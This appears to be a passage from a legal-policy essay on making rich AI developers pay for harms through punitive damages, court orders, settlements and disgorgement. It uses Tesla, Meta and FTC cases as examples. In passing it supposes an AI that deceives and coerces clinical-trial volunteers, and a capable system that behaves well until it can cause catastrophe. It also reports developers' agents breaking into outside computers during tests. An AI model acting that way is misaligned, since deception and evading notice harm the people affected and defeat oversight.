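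The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the innovation argument in more detail. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these were not standard in 2019, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane could itself cause crashes. It predicts that a carmaker that offers one safety feature and then pays $200 million for not offering three more may decide to offer none. The withdrawal of useful drugs and implants shows that this is possible, but the brief does not measure how carmakers have responded.

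Tesla has changed its product since the verdict, but probably more because of regulators. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla kept the name for six months after the verdict, then agreed in February 2026 to drop it to avoid a 30-day ban on selling cars in the state. It also stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek's reports do not describe Tesla adding any of the three features because of the verdict.

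The verdict had a clearer effect on other lawsuits. Tesla has since settled at least four more Autopilot cases, and dozens are pending. If the verdict makes all these cases more expensive to resolve, it can cost Tesla far more than $243 million. A lobbying firm also began working for Tesla in Florida on liability for driver-assistance systems. A Florida state senator had proposed a bill to limit punitive damages against makers of these systems to narrow circumstances, but it died in committee in March. Tesla evidently takes this kind of liability seriously, even if the money has not yet visibly changed how its cars work.

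### Weil's proposal to charge for disasters that didn't happen

Multiplying damages makes up for accidents that go unpunished because victims don't sue or can't prove their case. Some AI accidents could go unpunished because they are too large for anyone to pay for, or because they leave nobody to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) using punitive damages for these as well. When a smaller accident revealed the same danger, courts would charge the developer for the catastrophe it had risked.

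His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the developer had released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and the developer could not have been sure the harm would be so limited.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each plaintiff should receive:

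S = N · (CP / CT) · (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes for which no court could collect damages. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total harm for which courts can award compensation, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share of that harm. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

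In an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil uses hypothetical odds of one in 10,000 that the system would kill a million people and one in a million that it would kill everyone. If each life counts as $10 million, roughly what US regulators use, the smaller catastrophe contributes $1 billion to N. Human extinction contributes $80 billion, even leaving out future generations, so N is $81 billion.

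Suppose the clinical trial injures 100 people, who lose $2 million each. If all the injuries are equally connected to the larger danger, each person receives 1% of N, or $810 million, on top of $2 million in compensation. Someone whose injury had a fifth of the average connection to the danger would receive $162 million. To avoid such windfalls, legislators could send part of the money to a fund for AI safety, as Weil suggests.

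Under the formula, the developer saves money by reducing the risk of catastrophe even if the smaller injuries continue. Halving N would save it $40.5 billion. If it instead halved the number of injuries, it would save $100 million in compensation but nothing in punitive damages, because the remaining 50 plaintiffs would divide the same $81 billion.

### Could courts do this?

No court has awarded damages on this basis, and Weil does not expect judges to start on their own. They would have to drop the recklessness requirement and accept punitive damages of 405 times compensation. If they kept to nine times, the 100 plaintiffs would receive $1.8 billion in punitive damages, about 2% of N.

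The nearest precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award over a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. Harm that never happened can therefore justify a larger award. But in *Philip Morris* the Court limited this to harm the plaintiff might have suffered, and almost all of N is harm to other people.

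A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, and Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair warning. Courts have had decades to adopt Polinsky and Shavell's much simpler multiplier and have not, which supports Weil's view that legislation is the more likely route.

Ramakrishnan thinks existing law can reach further than Weil allows. Weil argues that in negligence cases courts consider only whether a developer took the usual precautions, not whether it should have released the model. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can find the release itself unreasonable. He argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended itself by saying it had no way to make a dangerous model safer. If he is right, courts could punish the worst launches without any legal reform, but they would still have no basis for charging the developer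 the whole of N.

### Who decides how likely the catastrophe was?

N depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which experts dispute. A chance of one in a billion would add $80 million to N, while a chance of one in a thousand would add $80 trillion. Each side would hire experts to defend its figure.

Weil answers that juries need not be accurate in each case as long as they are right on average, because a developer responds to the damages it expects. He would have evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate how likely it was to be capable of each and how likely it would be to try if it was. A 5% chance that it was capable of one of them and a one in 10,000 chance that it would then try would give a combined probability of one in 200,000. The jury would rely on what a reasonable developer should have known at launch.

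That would help, but the errors still might not average out. A rich developer can pay for more experts and knows its own model better than anyone, so juries might consistently set N too low. They might also set it too high after hearing from people the system had just injured.

LawAI, a research institute, published a post defending liability on the ground that it needs no advance agreement about risk, because courts act on injuries that have already occurred. That reasoning holds for compensation but not for N, which measures injuries that have not occurred. To set N, jurors would have to take up the same dispute over how dangerous AI is that legislators would otherwise face.

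The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more mechanical rule, in which courts would check an accident against a fixed list of danger signs and raise punitive damages with the number present. Developers could predict these damages more easily. Weil objects that the list gives every sign equal weight, and that juries would still have to decide whether a system was, for example, improving itself.

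### Too few warnings, or too many suppressed

Weil's scheme needs smaller accidents to be much more common than catastrophes. He calculates in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if 1,000 warning accidents are likely for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable sum. He told AXRP that liability policies currently go up to about $10 billion. With 1,000 warnings, the scheme could then cover a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, or a million deaths at $10 million each. With only ten, it could cover 10,000 deaths.

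The break-in at Hugging Face resembles the kind of accident Weil describes, and it suggests that warnings do happen. But a more capable system might behave well until it could do something far worse, giving courts no warning they could use.

Developers would also have a strong reason to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings. Weil acknowledges the danger that they would do this and leave the large risk in place. In the clinical-trial example, a developer that prevented all 100 injuries would have no plaintiffs and owe nothing, even if N were still $81 billion.

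The strength of this temptation depends on a detail that Weil leaves unclear. He defines CT as the harm expected from the system, but then says that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system has actually done. Suppose the clinical-trial accident had a 10% chance of happening.

| | CT is the harm that occurred | CT is the harm expected at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Value of CT | $200 million | $20 million |
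| Punitive damages if the accident happens | $81 billion | $810 billion |
| Punitive damages the developer expects at launch | $8.1 billion | $81 billion |
| Saving in expected punitive damages if it makes the small accident half as likely | about $4 billion | none |

If courts base punitive damages on the harm that occurred, the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the risk, and it can halve that expected payment without making a catastrophe any less likely. Basing them on the expected harm solves both problems unless the developer prevents the small accidents altogether. But the award after a single accident then becomes so large that only the very richest developers could hope to pay it.

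### Raising liability for ordinary accidents

A simpler rule would charge developers more than the harm for every ordinary accident, without estimating N. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model this rule for products such as self-driving cars, where the maker decides how much to leave to the AI. The AI can injure third parties in ordinary accidents, and there is a small risk of a disaster. The maker could not pay for all the harm from a disaster, so it gives the AI too much autonomy.

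Suppose that making a product more autonomous would earn its maker an extra $25 million, but would add $10 million to the expected harm from ordinary accidents and $30 million to the expected harm from disasters. If the maker would have to pay only for the ordinary accidents, it would make the change, although society would lose $15 million. If courts charged four times the harm for ordinary accidents, the change would cost the maker $40 million in expected damages, and it would not go ahead. Chen and Hua find that raising liability in this way can benefit society even if it discourages some research and development.

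The rule works less well when the maker can research ways to prevent disasters specifically. If $5 million of research would eliminate the $30 million disaster risk but leave ordinary accidents unchanged, it would save the maker nothing, whatever courts charged for ordinary accidents. Under Weil's formula, the research would lower the maker's damages, but only if a jury could tell that N had fallen. Chen and Hua conclude that no level of liability produces the best outcome in this case, and that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

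## Court orders and settlements that change the product

A firm can risk an accident and pay damages if it happens, however high they are. A court order removes that choice. If a judge forbids a developer from releasing a model until outsiders have tested it, the developer cannot lawfully release it early and offer to pay for any injuries.

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways to protect a right. Under a liability rule, people may infringe someone's right if they pay a sum that a court sets. Under a property rule, they need the owner's consent and must pay whatever the owner asks. Damages follow a liability rule, while an injunction protects the plaintiff with a property rule.

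Suppose a factory's fumes do $10 million of harm to its neighbours, and closing the factory would cost its owner $50 million. If the neighbours can get only damages, the owner pays $10 million and keeps the factory running. If they can get an injunction, the owner has to buy their consent to keep it running, and they could hold out for nearly $50 million. That price depends on what the factory is worth to the owner, so the owner of a more profitable factory might have to pay more for the same harm.

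An order can therefore cost a large firm far more than a small one, even though both would owe the same compensation. At October's pace, Anthropic takes in about $1.6 billion a week. If a judge took its models off the market for a week, it would lose about 160 times the $10 million award in the earlier example. A start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue would lose about $100,000 from the same order.

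Investors in the richest firms seem to take such orders seriously. In September 2025, federal judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser in a statutory antitrust case, not a tort case. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, rose about 9% the next day, adding more than $200 billion to its value. Part of the rise came from other lenient terms in the ruling, such as letting Google keep paying Apple to feature its search engine.

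An order can also make a firm take precautions before anyone has been hurt. If m is the chance that the court discovers a violation, F is the penalty and c is the cost of obeying, a firm that cares only about money obeys when

m · F > c

In the testing example, the developer skips tests that cost $40 million because it expects to pay for only one accident in three. If a judge had ordered the tests, the developer could be penalized for skipping them even if no accident happened or the victims couldn't prove their case. With a nine-in-ten chance that the violation would be discovered, a penalty of $45 million would be enough to make the developer run the tests. If testing also meant losing $60 million of sales to a rival, the penalty would have to exceed $111 million.

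A rich firm can sometimes still pay to avoid a court order. A family that wins an injunction can agree to give it up for money, and any strangers the order would have protected then lose that protection and receive nothing. An attorney general answers to voters and so should be less willing to make such a deal, though a state may also accept money in place of stricter terms.

### When judges grant an injunction

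In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute, the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction must show four things:

- The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury, meaning one that money cannot undo.
- Damages would not be an adequate remedy.
- The hardship to the plaintiff without an order outweighs the hardship to the defendant with one.
- An order would not harm the public interest.

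A death or serious injury easily counts as irreparable harm, but the comparison of hardships tends to favour a rich defendant, because an order costs more when it restricts a more valuable business. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that dust and vibration from a cement plant were harming the neighbours. The plant had cost more than $45 million, while the neighbours' permanent loss was $185,000. The court let the company keep operating once it had paid them that sum, replacing a property rule with a liability rule.

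A developer whose chatbot has a billion users would make the same argument. The plaintiff's best answer is to ask for a narrower order. A judge who would never shut down ChatGPT might order OpenAI to alert parents when a child talks about suicide.

States can often get an injunction more easily than private plaintiffs can. Consumer-protection statutes usually let an attorney general seek one against deceptive practices, and many courts don't require the attorney general to prove irreparable injury.

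A state can also sue for public nuisance, a tort that covers unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the use of a clean river. The court can order the defendant to abate the nuisance, meaning to end it and repair its effects. States and cities have used this tort against makers of lead paint and opioids. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million towards removing lead paint from homes in California. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that public nuisance did not cover the sale of lawful products.

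An abatement order does not always change what a firm does. If the judge only orders the firm to pay into a fund, it can pay and carry on as before, just as it could after an award of damages.

### What happens to a firm that disobeys

A firm that disobeys a court order is in contempt. The judge can impose a fine that grows every day until the firm obeys, make it compensate the plaintiff, or in extreme cases jail the managers responsible. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court said that judges must consider a defendant's resources when they set a fine for contempt, so Alphabet should face a larger fine than a start-up for the same disobedience. But a judge who wants to punish a firm, and not just make it obey, may need a criminal trial. In 1994 the Supreme Court set aside $52 million in fines against a miners' union because no jury had heard the case.

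Rich firms sometimes test how little they can do to comply with a court order. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let app makers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed this but charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made that way, which left app makers with little reason to use the option. In April 2025 she found Apple in contempt, barred it from charging any commission on those purchases and asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges. An appeals court later upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a complete ban on commissions went too far.

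A firm that can afford the penalty for violating an order can choose to pay it instead of obeying. Meta, then called Facebook, paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 FTC privacy order. In the 2026 trial over Instagram and Facebook, the states showed the jury a 2023 slide deck about how Meta's Instagram division responded to regulation. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). A witness who had co-written the deck said he did not remember writing that slide.

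### The cases Meta lost in 2026

The social media cases are the best recent evidence of how a very rich firm responds to a combination of damages, penalties and orders. The table shows how long Meta takes to bring in revenue equal to each sum.

| Case | Plaintiff | Legal basis | Sum for Meta | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, March | One user | Tort | $4.2 million | 9 minutes |
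| New Mexico verdict, March | State | Consumer-protection statute | $375 million | 13 hours |
| New Mexico abatement fund, August | State | Public nuisance, a tort | $567 million | 19 hours |
| New Mexico privacy judgment | State | Statute | $25 billion | 35 days |
| Multistate settlement, August | 51 attorneys general | Statutes | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years | 17 to 24 days |

The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, and Meta's share was $4.2 million. That sum is very small for Meta, but the case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. Thousands are pending against social media companies. If Meta had to pay the same amount in 2,000 of them, it would owe $8.4 billion.

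The same week, a New Mexico jury returned its $375 million verdict over child safety. ICLE's *Treating Speech as a Bug, Not a Feature* argues that both verdicts threaten free expression by weakening the legal protections that let platforms host what their users say. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for the abatement fund, bringing the total in that case to $942 million.

The $25 billion judgment came in a separate New Mexico case about data privacy. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) describes the case as one of a series the state has won against Meta. The judgment exceeds the total the 51 attorneys general could receive and amounts to nearly $12,000 for each person in New Mexico. If it survives on appeal, it will show that one small state can threaten a trillion-dollar firm with a serious loss. But the state won it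 under a statute, and no family could claim such a sum for a single injury.

The August settlement also rests on statutes. The trial included consumer-protection claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and claims by 29 states under the federal law on children's data, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Attorneys general who had no claims at the trial joined the settlement.

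### What Meta agreed to in August

Meta has to limit users aged 13 to 17 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. It also has to mute notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes and offer a non-personalised feed. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, adds that Meta must block teenagers from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Most of these settings apply by default, and a parent can change them. The obligations last ten years.

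These rules depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that within a year the company must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must both approve an independent auditor, who can question staff and examine raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

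Meta owes about $5 billion of the money only if its rivals accept similar limits and pay comparable sums. In that case Meta must also tighten its own limits to one hour a day and block teenagers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The Daily Journal reported that the tighter limits would start automatically after five years, but Keller describes them as conditional, as do Bansal and Hendrix. Calvert identifies the rivals as Google and TikTok, while Bansal and Hendrix also include Snap.

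A rival can meet the condition by settling with the states, becoming subject to an equivalent law or complying voluntarily with outside verification. Meta also protected itself against newcomers. The condition may no longer count as met if a similar app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who use it for half an hour a day for four months.

Reported totals for Meta's settlements range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion, mainly because they cover different agreements. Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* reports that the multistate group will receive between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, and Texas more than $1 billion under a separate deal. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) combines the two for a total of about $18 billion. Scientific American cites Meta's figures of $12.7 billion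 guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional, which also add up to $18 billion and therefore seem to include Texas. The Daily Journal's $16.7 billion is probably an error, since the yearly payments it lists add up to $17 billion.

The court has approved the settlement, though some early reports call it a proposal. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had handled the Apple case, received the document on 26 August and entered the consent judgment the same day. Meta doesn't have to pay a state until that state also has its own consent judgment, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

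### A forced redesign or cheap protection?

The states were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to Calvert. That was about 14% of Meta's market value, enough to worry a board. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement proved "the prospect of paying real money works". In Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026), Leah Plunkett, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, calls the deal "paradigm-shifting".

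Others think Meta got a bargain. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) also describes the deal as a way to constrain TikTok and YouTube. James Uthmeier of Florida, which did not join the settlement, called it "peanuts" (*Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, Canadian Lawyer). Meta is guaranteed to pay $1.2 billion a year for ten years, and each payment is less than two days of its revenue. At a discount rate of 8%, the ten payments are worth about $9 billion today.

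These claims are compatible because the threat of an enormous judgment could force Meta to settle and still leave it with good terms. A payment of $9 billion is small for Meta, but a company should be willing to pay that much to avoid a 4.5% chance of losing $200 billion. If Meta's lawyers put the chance at 10%, settling saved the company about $11 billion in expected penalties, before the cost of the product changes.

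The product changes may cost Meta more than the payments do. If they reduced its revenue by 1%, it would lose about $2.6 billion a year, more than twice the guaranteed instalment. It is uncertain whether they will reduce revenue that much. Meta had already introduced accounts with automatic protections for teenagers in 2024, and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that the settlement does not cover infinite scroll, the design that keeps adding posts as a user reaches the end of a page.

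Parents can lift the time limits, but very few users seem to change default settings, so the limits will probably stay on in most cases. Judge Gonzalez Rogers worried about teenagers finding ways around the controls and about those whose parents cannot supervise them, but did not want to prolong the case "for a tweak".

The earlier example of a race helps explain Meta's interest in its rivals. In that example, a developer that tests would pay up to $60 million for a rule that made its rival test too. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet a limit on one app move to another. If that is true, a rule for every platform would protect both teenagers and Meta's market share. Spangler reports in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (2026) that researchers also think the deal will work only if the other platforms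 join.

The conditional payment is more troubling. Keller calls it a "bounty" that Meta pays state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. TikTok copied the idea a month later, agreeing to pay Alabama $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller considers TikTok's promises to protect teenagers weaker than Meta's. A state that earns more when other states settle has less reason to insist on strict terms. Calvert mentions critics who see the Meta deal as "regulatory capture via litigation", in which a company uses a lawsuit to shape the rules for its whole industry.

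Meta's settlement also leaves it facing claims from hundreds of school districts and individuals, with another bellwether trial due in February 2027. The Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's attempt to stop the losses from such suits would fail.

### Orders that could reach a frontier developer

King thinks the Meta settlement puts AI developers "on notice" that they will not have five to seven years to work out how to treat children. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October make many of the same accusations as the states that sued Meta. Bernard and Hendrix describe claims that OpenAI's models flatter users and mimic emotion to keep them engaged, and that the company collects children's data without proper consent. Orders about age checks or alerts to parents would therefore resemble the Meta settlement.

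The demands about frontier development go further. Florida has asked for an order against developing new models without independent safeguards, and some of the October suits seek limits on AI that improves itself. Iowa's separate claim over testing autonomous agents follows the break-in at Hugging Face. The table compares orders that plaintiffs have sought, or could seek, by how easily a judge could check whether the developer obeyed.

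| Order | People it mainly protects | How a judge could check |
|---|---|---|
| Verify ages and alert parents | Young users | Measure errors and missed alerts |
| Stop calling the product safe | Users and their parents | Read the advertising |
| Keep agents isolated from the internet during hacking tests | Strangers | Inspect the test system and its logs |
| Let outside experts test each model before release | Users and strangers | Read the experts' report |
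| Develop no new model without independent safeguards | Strangers | Decide which safeguards are enough |
| Limit AI that improves itself | Strangers | Decide what counts as self-improvement |

An order to isolate agents during tests looks like the most promising way to reduce harm to third parties. It requires a specific action, costs little compared with the company's revenue and addresses a kind of accident that has already happened. Unlike the halt to some hacking tests that the attorneys general requested in August, it would also let OpenAI keep learning what its models can do.

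If a court ordered testing before release, a developer could no longer avoid studies whose results might help plaintiffs. The order would have to specify who chooses the testers, which dangers they look for, and whether the developer must delay the release if they find one. If it required only a report, a developer racing its competitors could publish alarming results and release the product the next day.

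The Meta settlement is a partial model. It includes an independent auditor, access to internal data and compulsory plans for correcting weaknesses. A developer might accept such terms to avoid a large penalty, and could ask the states to impose them on its rivals too. A judge would find it much harder to impose such terms after a trial.

### Showing that harm is about to happen

Most plaintiffs sue over an injury that is already complete, but an injunction governs future conduct. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom the police had choked during a traffic stop could not seek an order against chokeholds, because he had not shown that they were likely to choke him again. He could still sue for damages. A family whose child has died faces the same objection in federal court, since no order can protect that child. State courts need not follow the federal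 rule, which helps explain why suing there appeals to plaintiffs.

A state can sue on behalf of residents who may be injured next, and it can cite the July and September incidents with OpenAI's agents as evidence of repetition. OpenAI can reply that it has halted the activity and added safeguards. Federal courts are suspicious of such assurances because a defendant who stops voluntarily could start again once the case ends, so they usually require the defendant to show that a repeat is very unlikely.

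If the danger is something no model has yet done, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the state would have to rely on predictions. Experts would disagree about those predictions, as they do about the probability of catastrophe in Weil's formula. A judge would need to find the harm likely before ordering a company to delay its main product, but would not need an exact probability.

A trial can also take years, by which time the developer will have replaced the model, so the plaintiff may need a preliminary injunction that applies while the case is pending. In federal court, the plaintiff normally has to provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. This rule directly helps large defendants, because no family could provide security for a delay that costs a developer $1 billion. However, judges can set a nominal sum, and many states exempt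 their own governments from the requirement.

### Free speech

The First Amendment prevents governments from restricting much of what companies publish. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the settlement includes limits on speech that states could not have imposed directly. Keller similarly argues that settlements can be a way around the Constitution, and adds that affected users, including children, have no real chance to object. A company can give up its own right to contest a rule, but teenagers who want to read Instagram at 1 a.m. did not agree to the settlement.

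An AI developer's free-speech defense would depend on what the court ordered. A ban on certain chatbot answers would raise the question of whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, which the judge in Garcia's case against Character.AI left open. A ban on publishing a model's code could fail because at least one federal appeals court has held that source code is speech. A duty to publish safety findings might count as compelled speech. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech and similar content.

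An order to keep agents out of other people's computers should be much easier to defend against a constitutional challenge, because breaking into a computer is not speech. Developers would find it hard to argue that the Constitution protects an internet connection in a hacking test. Orders like these could also do the most to protect strangers from accidents during testing.

### Judges, auditors and Congress

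Few judges could say whether a safety test was good enough. In the Google case, Judge Mehta remarked that predicting the future was not exactly a judge's forte. He created a technical committee to help carry out his order, and a judge in an AI case could do the same or appoint an independent expert. But federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must or must not do. An order to isolate the test system from the internet meets that standard more easily than an order to develop no model without adequate safeguards. If the order were vague, the developer might persuade an appeals court to overturn it, or might interpret it in its own favor, as Apple did with the order against it.

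But detailed orders go out of date. Meta's settlement lasts ten years, and a list of AI tests from 2026 would probably be useless long before 2036. The parties could let experts update the list, but the developer would want a say in choosing the experts.

Outside monitoring can fail even when the rules are clear. Under Facebook's 2012 privacy order, the accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working. A year later the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In the formula for obedience, a weak auditor lowers m. If the chance of discovering that a developer had skipped the $40 million tests fell from nine in ten to one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter this. The Meta settlement requires confidential reports, which also prevent outside researchers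 from noticing what the auditor missed.

Congress could make many of these questions irrelevant by overriding state law, as Anthropic's draft bill would partly have done. Keller attributes the states' lawsuits partly to Congress's failure to act on child safety. A federal law on AI testing might prevent state courts from ordering anything stricter. Developers could reasonably argue for a single standard, because without one a judge in Florida could delay a model for users in every state and a judge in Iowa could impose conflicting terms. Congress could also override state courts' orders but keep claims for compensation, leaving injured people with the remedy that rich developers can most easily afford.

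## Giving up profits, data or models

A rich firm can easily afford compensation because the sum depends on what the victim lost. Disgorgement makes the firm give up its gains, so the amount owed grows with the firm's success.

Suppose a start-up and a large developer each train a chatbot on a million people's private messages without permission. The start-up earns $200,000 from the messages and the large developer earns $300 million. Few victims can prove that they lost money, so compensation would cost either firm little. Disgorgement would cost the start-up $200,000 and the large developer $300 million. If disgorgement were certain, neither firm would profit from using the messages.

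### When taking the gain is not enough

Polinsky and Shavell (1993) showed in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that disgorgement can fail to deter if a court underestimates the defendant's gain even slightly. If someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act and the court puts the gain at $950, the act still earns them $50, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. Damages based on the victim's loss would deter the act even if the court put a $200,000 loss at only $20,000.

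DuPont's incinerator would have cost $18.8 million in 1984 values. If DuPont had known that a court would make it give up what it saved by not building it, but the court had put the saving at $17 million, the company would still have come out $1.8 million ahead. The pollution did at least $369 million of harm.

Polinsky and Shavell also worked through an example in which a million imaginary people can each gain between $1 and $100 by causing a victim to lose between $1 and $100. Courts misjudge both amounts by up to $1, and people know the error in advance. Awards based on gain then leave society 32% worse off than perfect deterrence would, while awards based on harm leave it less than 1% worse off. If courts misjudge harm by up to $25, the figures rise to 35% and 4%.

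For AI accidents, a bigger problem is that carelessness usually injures nobody. In the testing example, the developer saves $40 million by skipping the tests. If it has to give up that saving only after an accident, and the chance of an accident is 2%, it expects to lose $800,000. It would run the tests only if the award exceeded $2 billion, or 50 times what it saved.

Polinsky and Shavell suggest courts could award the gain plus a margin to cover likely errors. A modest margin might be enough for a wrong that is always discovered, but for a rare accident it would have to be 49 times the gain, and judges would probably treat that as punitive damages.

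### Where American law allows it

Courts order disgorgement mainly when someone knowingly violates a right that resembles property. In the US Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch describes a Kentucky man who charged tourists to see a cave, about a third of which lay under a neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property and lost nothing, but a court gave him a third of the profits. In another case, a court made a company hand over what it earned by using someone else's idle egg-washing machine.

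People whose private messages a developer took would have a similar argument. A family whose child died because of a careless release usually would not, since negligence law compensates the family for its loss. Even if the developer knew the model was dangerous, the family would have to show what the developer gained by violating that family's rights in particular. A jury that awards punitive damages can consider how profitable the conduct was, but this does not entitle the family to the profits.

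Regulators have wider powers, though the Supreme Court has limited them:

- In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), it held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, can take only a wrongdoer's net profits and must generally return them to victims.
- In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), it held that the statute the FTC usually relied on in court did not let it recover money for past wrongs.
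- In *Sripetch*, decided in June 2026, it held unanimously that the SEC need not prove that investors lost money. The SEC had sought more than $4.1 million from a man who promoted cheap shares and then sold them at a higher price.

*Sripetch* did not decide whether the SEC may keep the money if it cannot find a practical way to return it to investors. Justice Clarence Thomas added that defendants in such cases should have a right to a jury. *AMG* concerned a federal statute, so it does not restrict attorneys general who sue under their own states' laws.

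The limit to net profits could protect a developer that loses money, as Anthropic does, because a court that counted all its costs would find no profit to take. The SEC could have more influence now that Anthropic and SpaceX have sold shares to the public. If a developer raised its share price by lying about its safety tests, the SEC could seek the extra money the developer received.

### Orders to delete models

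Since 2019 the FTC has also made companies delete data and the models they built with it. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data "or any algorithm developed using it" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). The table shows four of the cases in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), by the law scholar Christina Lee.

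| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users of its photo app about facial recognition and used their photos to develop its own | Facial data from users who had not consented, and models built with users' biometric data |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its Kurbo app collected children's data without their parents' consent | The data, and models built with it |
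| Ring (2023) | It gave staff and contractors access to video from customers' homes | Recordings and facial data from before March 2018, and models built with them |
| Rite Aid (2023) | It used facial recognition carelessly to look for shoplifters | Photos and videos from the system, and models built with them |

The Rite Aid case is the closest to a claim of negligence. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain had not tested the accuracy of its facial recognition system or trained its staff properly. In one incident, the system matched a Black woman to a record that described "a white lady with blonde hair". The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, but it did not specifically require anyone to delete the outside suppliers' model that had made the mistakes.

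None of the FTC's orders covered a frontier model, and no American court seems to have ordered a developer to delete one. All the companies agreed to the FTC's terms in settlements except Cambridge Analytica, which had already closed and did not contest the order. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not order. When Texas sued Meta over facial recognition, it asked the court to make Meta delete its algorithms, but the $1.4 billion settlement did not require this.

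Other countries have gone further. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay, a large Chinese payments company, to destroy a model that estimated which users were likely to run short of money. Alipay had built the model with data about some 40 million people who had not properly consented.

The FTC may be losing interest in such orders. Its 2026 settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match did not require them to pay anything or delete any data, according to Law360. In December 2025 it also cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, because the case placed an undue burden on AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*).

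### What deletion would cost a frontier developer

Losing a current model would hurt even the richest developers. If Anthropic had to withdraw its models and needed three months to train replacements, it would lose about $20 billion in revenue at its October pace. But by the time a court ordered a developer to delete a model, the developer would probably have replaced it. Few users still chose GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it, so an order to delete it then would have cost the company almost nothing.

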